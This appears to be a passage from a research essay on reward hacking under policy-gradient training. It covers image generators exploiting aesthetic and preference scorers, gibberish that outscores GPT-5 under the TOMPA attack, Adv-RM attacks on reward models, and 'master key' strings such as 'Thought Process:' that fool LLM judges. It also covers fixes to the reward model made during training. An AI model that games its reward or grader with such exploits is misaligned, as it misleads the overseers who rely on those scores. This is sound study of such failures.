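On the training prompts, DDPO raised the aesthetic score a little under half as much as AlignProp did, and the HPSv2 score about a quarter as much. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that AlignProp is 25 times as data-efficient as DDPO. On the same hardware, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. However, 2.8 is only slightly above the starting score.

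Clark and colleagues report a larger gap on the aesthetic score, where DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Their DDPO figure, a reward of 7.4 after 50,000 queries, comes from a rerun by Black, because the original code for the aesthetic reward had a bug.

These factors are large, but far smaller than the number of colour values in a picture, which is 786,432 at the 512 × 512 resolution used here. The worst-case theory for searches without gradients would allow a factor of about that size. DDPO's 50,000 queries also covered 45 prompts, so it used about 1,100 per prompt, compared with the median of 11,550 that NES needed to attack one picture. The tasks differ, since raising an average score is easier than forcing a chosen label, but policy gradient still raised a learned score on large pictures without the input gradient.

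People who compared pictures from AlignProp and DDPO preferred AlignProp's for image quality 82% of the time and for agreement with the prompt 64% of the time. At that stage of training, then, some of AlignProp's higher scores still reflected better pictures rather than more exploitation of HPSv2.

### Misspelt numbers and other exploits

The clearest example of policy gradient exploiting a reward comes from an experiment on counting. Black and colleagues gave DDPO prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. A model called LLaVA described each picture in words, and a second program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The policy learned to write the number on the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

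Researchers already knew that text in a picture can mislead models of this kind, and call this a typographic attack. Here policy gradient found the attack from scores alone. Standard backpropagation wouldn't have worked with this judge, because LLaVA's description is made of discrete words.

The generator's training on natural pictures may even have helped it find the exploit. Many pictures on the web contain lettering, so Stable Diffusion probably produced some letters before reinforcement learning began, and the misspelt words suggest that text only had to roughly resemble a number to earn reward. If so, the policy could approach the exploit gradually. Black and colleagues illustrate the exploit but do not say how often it occurred, so their example shows that policy gradient can find such an error, but not how reliably.

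They also trained the generator to make pictures with the largest possible JPEG files. The policy first added noise and sharp edges, and eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. This shows that, without a KL penalty, policy gradient can make a generator trained on natural pictures stop producing them when the reward favours other images. The result didn't come from an error in a reward model, since file size is not a learned reward.

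A smaller experiment used ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the reward and the aesthetic predictor as an independent check. The aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 queries for one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park". Black and colleagues did not consider the damage severe. For their main results, they selected the last version of each model before it visibly deteriorated, so those pictures show little about the effects of longer training.

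DRaFT's pictures also degenerated. With the aesthetic reward, they improved at first and then became nearly identical, even when Clark and colleagues randomly disabled 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training. When the reward was how well a picture matched its prompt, as measured by the image-and-text model CLIP, the score kept rising while the pictures got worse.

DRaFT was also used to attack an image classifier by fine-tuning the generator. The prompt named one animal, such as a mouse, and the reward was high when a ResNet-50 labelled the picture "cat". The resulting animals mostly kept their shapes but had cat-like textures.

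### GRPO on newer generators

In the three years since these first experiments, developers have moved to newer generators, and many train them with versions of GRPO. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) applies it to flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the method adds noise to the sampler, scores only the final pictures, and normalizes rewards by the standard deviation across the whole batch instead of the group. Training still doesn't use the reward model's input gradient, and the exploits have continued.

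*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a training run with the HPSv2 reward model in which the reward kept rising while image quality began to collapse around step 160, with severe oversaturation. With the UnifiedReward model, images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. The paper attributes these failures to GRPO dividing by the standard deviation within a group, which magnifies tiny score differences. An error that raises the score only slightly can therefore have a large effect on training. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation, as Flow-GRPO does, weakens this effect when scores for other prompts vary more.

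Some of the damage comes from the training rule. According to *GRPO-Guard* (2025), the clipping that should limit each update fails in Flow-GRPO and a similar method. In runs that rewarded legible text, lettering filled more and more of the picture until the policy produced correct text and little else. Repairing the clipping gave better pictures at a similar training reward. Two policy gradient runs can therefore reach similar scores with different amounts of exploitation.

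A KL penalty can preserve image quality that the task's reward doesn't measure, without lowering the task score. In Flow-GRPO's experiments on arranging objects as the prompt described, the generator scored 0.95 with or without the penalty. Without it, all five separate measures of image quality and human preference were lower, and one was 2.77 instead of 4.01.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested several rewards on Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from discrete tokens, as a language model builds text. The rewards were a human-preference score, an object detector, a model that checks agreement with the prompt, and a combination of the first two. All of them led to structural faults, such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets, and the preference score also led to oversaturated colours. The identity that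 links policy gradient to the input gradient doesn't apply to discrete tokens, so reward exploitation doesn't depend on it.

To find out why, they used reward models to score 202 pairs of pictures, each pair containing one picture with visible faults and one without. The preference score was higher for the faulty picture in 94 pairs, and the aesthetic predictor's score was higher for it in 118. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143. So these reward models often failed to penalise faults, which is a smaller error than giving a faulty picture an extremely high score. A policy can pick up such faults while improving something else, without searching for them.

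Although the trained models were worse in some respects, all of them scored higher for realism on the WISE benchmark than the original Janus-Pro, which scored 0.355. Training on the preference score raised this to 0.452, and adding a reward that penalised visible faults raised it to 0.576.

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across the field: late in training, rewards keep rising while artefacts appear and colours become oversaturated. One remedy it covers penalises the model for moving away from real data, and its developers tested this in more than a million GPU hours of training. Methods that use the reward model's gradient also suffer from reward hacking, according to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which adds that stopping training early avoids the collapse without removing its causes.

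### Whether the input gradient leads to different exploits

There is a theoretical reason to expect a difference. For continuous outputs, the expected policy gradient update follows the reward's slope averaged over the sampler's noise. Suppose that along some direction the score contains a small ripple, $a\sin(\omega s)$, where $s$ is the distance moved. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ turns it into

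$$e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}\,a\sin(\omega s).$$

If $\omega\sigma=3$, only about 1% of the ripple is left. Policy gradient should therefore hardly respond to patterns much finer than its own noise, while backpropagation follows them exactly. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) makes a similar argument. Hong and colleagues credit earlier work on reinforcement learning for diffusion models with the idea that direct gradients encourage more exploitation.

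The generator reduces this difference. Under either method, the same denoising network and decoder have to produce the pattern for many prompts and starting noises, so a perturbation that fools the reward model on only one picture is of little use. The exploits found so far look similar where researchers have used both methods to maximise the same kind of reward.

| Reward | Policy gradient | Backpropagation |
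|---|---|---|
| Hard to compress as a JPEG | High-frequency noise without recognisable content (Black and colleagues) | Strong high-frequency texture, and an octopus with more than eight arms (Clark and colleagues) |
| HPSv2 | Severe oversaturation (*Pref-GRPO*) | More colourful, less photorealistic pictures (Clark and colleagues) |
| LAION aesthetic | Artistic drawings in place of naturalistic pictures (Black and colleagues) | Nearly identical stylised pictures (Clark and colleagues) |

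The HPSv2 row is the most informative, because the reward is a learned model and both methods exploited its tendency to score strong colour highly. High-frequency patterns appear under both methods in the first row, but there the reward is for producing them. Even when Clark and colleagues used the gradient of an image classifier, the successful pictures had visible cat-like textures rather than the faint perturbations of a pixel attack.

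There is good evidence that the two methods share broad exploits. These runs did not show that backpropagation adds fine pixel patterns of its own, but nobody looked for such patterns systematically. To test for them, one could train both generators to the same reward, blur their pictures slightly, and compare how far the scores fall.

Comparing the methods at the same reward matters because existing comparisons don't separate the effect of the gradient from the amount of optimisation. DDPO ended well below AlignProp on HPSv2, so it may not yet have reached the scores at which exploits become common. DDPO also trained all the denoising network's weights and needed random noise at every step, while DRaFT and AlignProp trained adapters, usually with a sampler that adds no noise after the start. DRaFT used much stronger weight decay than DDPO, and AlignProp's random truncation also guarded against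 collapse. The adapters alone don't explain AlignProp's higher reward, since it still reached a reward of 3.09 without them.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison. They trained generators to produce in a few steps what the original model produces in many. The reward was the similarity between the two models' pictures, as measured by one or four frozen image networks. For each reward, both methods trained adapters and used the same starting weights, prompts, batch size and training budget. The table gives the FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), with the standard deviation across repeated runs.

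| Generator | Reward | Before training | Policy gradient | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | One network | 35.04 | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | Four networks | 35.04 | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion | One network | 31.45 | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion | Four networks | 31.45 | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

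Policy gradient gave better pictures in all four comparisons, though on ImageNet the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Backpropagation also gained more from the four-network reward, which is harder to exploit than a single network. Both results could mean that backpropagation exploited the reward more, or that it learned less because its backward pass covered only part of the sampling chain and its sampler added no noise. FID can't distinguish these explanations.

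Policy gradient did exploit the reward when training continued. Tighkhorshid and colleagues had stopped the Stable Diffusion runs after 20 epochs, or 320 sampled pictures. When they extended one run to 50 epochs, the pictures showed structured artefacts by epoch 35, after only about 560 samples, and the reward didn't penalise them. They attribute the artefacts to changes that the policy can make without losing reward because the frozen networks barely respond to them. On the smaller ImageNet pictures, the same rewards remained useful for longer.

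## Policy gradient against language reward models

Developers use policy gradient mostly on language models, but tokens are discrete, so the mathematical link to the input gradient does not hold there. Only experiments can show whether a policy can find a language reward model's errors from scores alone. In one set of runs, researchers deliberately moved the search out of natural language, and the policy found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scores far above good answers. Policies that started from ordinary text found other errors.

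### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for text that a reward model would score highly but any reader would dismiss. Their attack, TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), scrambles the policy's output before the reward model scores it.

A language model outputs token numbers, which a tokenizer turns into text. TOMPA changes what the numbers stand for. In one version, a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary swaps each token for another. In the other, the policy and the reward model come from different model families, and the reward model's tokenizer decodes the policy's numbers unchanged. Either way, a sensible sentence from the policy reaches the reward model as nonsense.

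Let $o$ be the tokens the policy samples, $\Phi$ the mapping and $D$ the step that turns tokens into text. Without GRPO's refinements, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r\big(x,D(\Phi(o))\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\,\right].$$

The scrambling is part of the scoring function, and policy gradient needs only the resulting score. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty. Each update used 64 prompts from real user conversations and eight responses to each prompt, so the reward model returned 512 scores. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

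The targets were two open reward models with 8 billion weights each, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. The Llama-based model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The test used 100 new prompts with eight responses each. A response succeeded if it outscored the answer OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to the same prompt.

| Text scored | Llama: mean score | Llama: success rate | Qwen: mean score | Qwen: success rate |
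|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Shuffled text before training | −18.15 | 1.125% | – | – |
| Shuffled text after training | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |
| Mismatched tokenizers after training | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |

Before training, the shuffled text scored well below random tokens and beat GPT-5 in only 9 of 800 tries. Training raised its mean score by 62 points. Random sequences of the full 2,048 tokens never beat GPT-5 on the Llama model, so neither strangeness nor length explains the result.

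One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained policy's response, after shuffling, repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among fragments of several languages. The Llama reward model scored it 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

The exploit also worked on prompts outside the training set, as one would expect if training favours errors that many prompts share. But against the Qwen model, the shuffled version failed 57 times in 800, and 48 of those failures came from six prompts on which all eight responses failed.

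The rise in the mean score doesn't settle whether a policy can approach such errors gradually. About one in ninety responses beat GPT-5 before training began, so part of the rise could come from the policy producing a few lucky responses more often, and the mean doesn't distinguish this from steady improvement. But with graded scores, the policy could also learn from differences between responses that all fell short of GPT-5.

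Zhang and colleagues checked whether shorter pieces of the gibberish would have scored well by themselves. They truncated the mismatched-tokenizer responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the beginnings. The shortest pieces had negative scores. The average was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, but above +30 at 2,048. During training the policy received scores only for complete responses, so it was not rewarded for beginnings that would score well by themselves. A developer who tested this reward model on excerpts of a few hundred tokens would have missed the error.

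### What the search cost

Zhang and colleagues don't state the total number of queries, but we can estimate it from their settings. At eight scores per prompt, one pass through the 10,000 training prompts would take about 156 updates and 80,000 scores. Ten passes would take 800,000 scores.

The NES attack needed a median of 11,550 queries to make a classifier give one picture a chosen label, and Square Attack needed 2,859. On the one-pass estimate, all of TOMPA's training used about as many queries as 7 NES attacks or 28 Square attacks. The trained policy could then attack new prompts without further queries, while NES and Square Attack would have to start again for each new picture.

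The NES attack that began with plain grey is a closer match because, like TOMPA, it didn't have to stay close to an original. It averaged 1,701 queries, so 80,000 would have been enough for 47 such attacks. The tasks still differ, since an image attack has to produce one label out of 1,000, while TOMPA only has to beat the score of another text. But the comparison leaves little support for the idea that one number per output is too weak a signal for a search over long texts.

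### What the scrambling leaves open

TOMPA is much weaker evidence against the argument that a trained generator keeps its samples natural. Ordinarily, a reward model scores nonsense only if the policy writes it, but in TOMPA the policy could write sensible sentences and still have nonsense scored from the first update. TOMPA also had no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting distribution.

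A KL penalty could make a large difference. At a strength of 0.1, a lead of 26 points over GPT-5's answers would offset the penalty on about 263 nats of divergence from the starting policy. Just 28 tokens that the starting policy would each have chosen once in ten thousand times would use that up, although repeating a pattern adds less divergence once the text has established it.

Still, the policy did stop writing ordinary prose. The shuffle always swaps a given token for the same replacement, so strings that repeat in the scrambled text must also repeat in what the policy wrote. Its training on human text didn't stop it from filling its responses with repetition when repetition scored well.

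The scrambling also made the search harder in one respect, because the policy could not use what it knew about graders to guess at an exploit, as an ordinary policy might. It could not work out from its knowledge of "Concat" which of its own tokens the random shuffle would turn into "Concat". Similar texts from the policy also might not be similar when they reached the reward model, so TOMPA's policy had to learn what scored well from the scores.

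### Starting from fluent text

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) also trained a policy to attack reward models, but they scored its text as written. The attacker was an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because a high score could equally mean that an answer is good, their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to automatically recognise bad answers with high scores.

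Let $r_1$ be the target's score, $r_2$ the second model's score, and $T(x)$ the average target score of the starting policy's answers to prompt $x$. The attacker's reward is

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y)&\text{if }r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ ensures that any answer below the threshold gets a lower reward than any answer above it. Bukharin and colleagues put both models' scores on a common scale and set $\lambda$ above 1. With $\lambda=10$, an answer that scores 1 on both models gets a reward of −9, while one that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model gets 31. Once the target's score is above the threshold, lowering the second model's score by a point increases the reward ten times as much as raising the target's score by a point.

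The attacker was trained with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline for each output is the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. As in TOMPA, it received the two reward models' scores but not their gradients.

Disagreement between reward models is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is large. In a test that used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among the starting policy's answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's answers (−0.70).

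Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models of the time, the largest with 340 billion weights. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the attacker's answer above another answer but a judge ranked the two the other way. For comparison, they trained a policy on the target's score alone, for three times as many updates as gave the best results.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Long ordinary training, human judges |
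|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures are the most reliable, because text that fools the target can also fool a language model used as a judge. That may explain why Llama 405B judged only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model successful, while people judged 83% successful.

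Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest model overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't transfer to the other at all. Even a policy that started with fluent text, which nobody scrambled, reached some gibberish.

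However, Adv-RM's objective uses a second reward model to reward the policy for writing badly. Ordinary training does not, and the last column of the table shows how much this matters. The contrast was sharper in the test with a simulated human judge. Under a strict definition of success, the judge had to put the answer near the bottom of the starting policy's range. Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt, while long ordinary training succeeded on 1.3%. Most answers from ordinary training were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting.

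That comparison supports the view that an ordinary policy tends to keep producing decent outputs, at least for a while. The ordinary run in the simulated test lasted only 150 updates, so it is weak evidence about longer training. Adv-RM's successes don't show what a longer run would find either, because its attacker looked for bad text with an above-average score, while an ordinary policy looks for the highest score it can get.

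### Two-word answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across an attack without looking for one. They were training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, and the policy learned to earn full reward by writing only "Thought Process:". The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model instructed to compare each answer with a reference answer and reply yes or no. The reward was 1 for yes and 0 for no.

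The training run used REINFORCE with a KL penalty of strength 0.01 and sampled four answers to each of 30,000 questions, for a total of 120,000 verdicts from the judge. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training. On 5,000 separate questions afterwards, 94% of the policy's answers were only "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

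This run had both restraints that TOMPA removed. The policy wrote plain English and was penalized for moving away from its starting point. The penalty was too weak to matter here. If the starting policy had given the two-word answer once in a million tries, making it the standard answer would have lowered the reward by about 0.14 points, while each yes was worth a full point.

The policy's training on human text probably made the exploit easier to find. Worked solutions often open with a phrase of this kind, so the policy only had to learn to stop early. Pass-or-fail rewards teach a policy little when its outputs very rarely fool the judge. But this answer was close to the policy's usual writing, so it may not have been rare, and the judge accepted it on most questions.

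Zhao and colleagues call such answers "master keys" and tried ten of them on other judges, using five sets of questions. "Thought process:" fooled the 72-billion-weight Qwen judge on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the set. A single colon fooled GPT-4o on up to 24%, and a blank space fooled Claude 4 Sonnet on 58% of one set of mathematics problems. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the figures don't apply to current models.

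Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 and 14 billion weights had good accuracy and few false acceptances, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the problem itself and then compares the reference with its own solution instead of with the answer it should be judging. When they left the question out of the judge's instructions, the 72-billion-weight model's average false acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, which fits that explanation. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so the explanation is incomplete.

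Zhao and colleagues also searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to three known keys, and found more that worked. One of these, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the school arithmetic problems. A policy doesn't have to find one exact string when many similar ones also earn the reward.

The collapse happened in one run, which Zhao and colleagues contrast with another that did not collapse. The collapse shows that policy gradient can find such an error by accident, but not how often it does.

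### Habits that spread through ordinary training

Recent runs on conventional reward models have produced less dramatic failures. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 35 billion weights to counsel patients and write short stories. The reward model for counselling was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the one for stories on the preferences of readers. Each run had 200 updates with 512 responses per update, so the reward model scored 102,400 responses.

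The reward model's scores rose throughout training, but scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. The counselling score dropped from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the story-writing score from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

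One reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and a story about a galactic empire may be good. A reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't detect that the policy has written the same story for everyone. These habits are therefore milder errors than gibberish that gets a record score. They are also better evidence about ordinary training, because nobody scrambled the text or rewarded the policy for writing badly.

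### Repairing the reward model during training

In all these attacks the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it. Developers can instead collect new human judgements during training and retrain the reward model, so that the policy has to exploit a model that keeps changing. Commenters on Gleave and McLean's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argue at length about whether this would work.

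A reader who disagrees with the essay argues that the reward model only has to be accurate on what the policy currently produces, not on every possible output. If the policy starts to exploit an error, the bad outputs appear among those that people review, and their corrections fix the reward model. On this view, poor robustness only means that training needs more human feedback, and larger models have so far tended to need less. The reader accepts that this works only if the policy cannot fool the reviewers.

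A defender of the essay agrees that enough rounds of correction would probably produce an accurate reward model, but doubts that the number would be practical. The number needed depends on how far each correction generalises. If a reward model has a thousand kinds of error, removing one kind per round takes a thousand rounds, while removing half of the remaining kinds per round takes about ten. In the first case, the defender says, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. The defender also notes that deliberate adversarial training has left other networks vulnerable, and sees no reason why the accidental adversarial training in reinforcement learning should work better.

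The reader answers that developers already train commercial models this way and that the need for feedback hasn't been a serious obstacle. The defender expects it to become one when developers want a policy to do much better than people at some task. Such a policy can't rely only on abilities it learned from human text, so it needs far more reinforcement learning, and people may not be able to review its outputs fast enough.

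They also disagree about the damage a policy does by exploiting its reward model. The reader expects the policy merely to become less useful, and expects developers to notice early and have a strong commercial incentive to fix it. The defender worries that once training has rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections might teach the policy to hide it better instead of removing it. The defender suggests training the policy for a while, collecting human feedback on the result, retraining the reward model, then returning the policy to its earlier state and repeating the training, so that the final policy would never have been rewarded for the errors that people caught.

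Adv-RM's retraining resembles this remedy because developers don't keep the policy that finds the errors. After each attack, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data. Each pair marked one of the attacker's answers as worse than an ordinary answer to the same prompt. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

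The attack had succeeded on nearly every prompt in the simulated test, but a couple of thousand examples were enough to defeat it, so the corrections must have generalised well beyond the answers in the data. In ordinary training, policies trained on the repaired reward model also stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many updates as policies trained on a standard one. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

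But the repair only covers errors that the attack can find. Adv-RM can't detect an answer that both reward models overrate, and nobody has reported trying TOMPA on the repaired models. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, probably because the attacker's answers were too similar. No person labelled the added pairs, so the experiment tests how well corrections generalise, not how quickly people can supply them.

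Zhao and colleagues' repair generalised too. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge with 7 billion weights accepted the ten master keys 0.1% of the time on average and at most 2.9% on any set of questions, although none of the ten was in its training data. Much of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. The tests used fixed phrases, so they don't show what a new policy would find if it trained against the repaired judge.

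Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the bad behaviour they had already found, then trained a new policy against it. One round of correction was not enough, and the new policy still exploited the reward model.

More frequent corrections worked better. Baldo and colleagues' main method, Dynalize, subtracts penalties from the reward model's score without changing the model. Every five updates, a language model reads 32 recent responses and may describe one new habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model checks every response for the habits described so far, and each one it finds lowers the score by half a point. In the counselling run, this process found 20 habits in 200 updates. The final benchmark score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without penalties, and the final score for stories was 60.5, compared with 54.8. Both were slightly below their peaks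 of 3.92 and 62.1.

New habits kept appearing after the penalties had suppressed earlier ones, as the defender would expect. But finding them required examining only about 1,280 of more than 100,000 responses, few enough for a small team to read. This supports the reader's view for habits that are obvious once someone looks, such as answering every prompt with a story about the galaxy, but not for errors that reviewers can't recognise.
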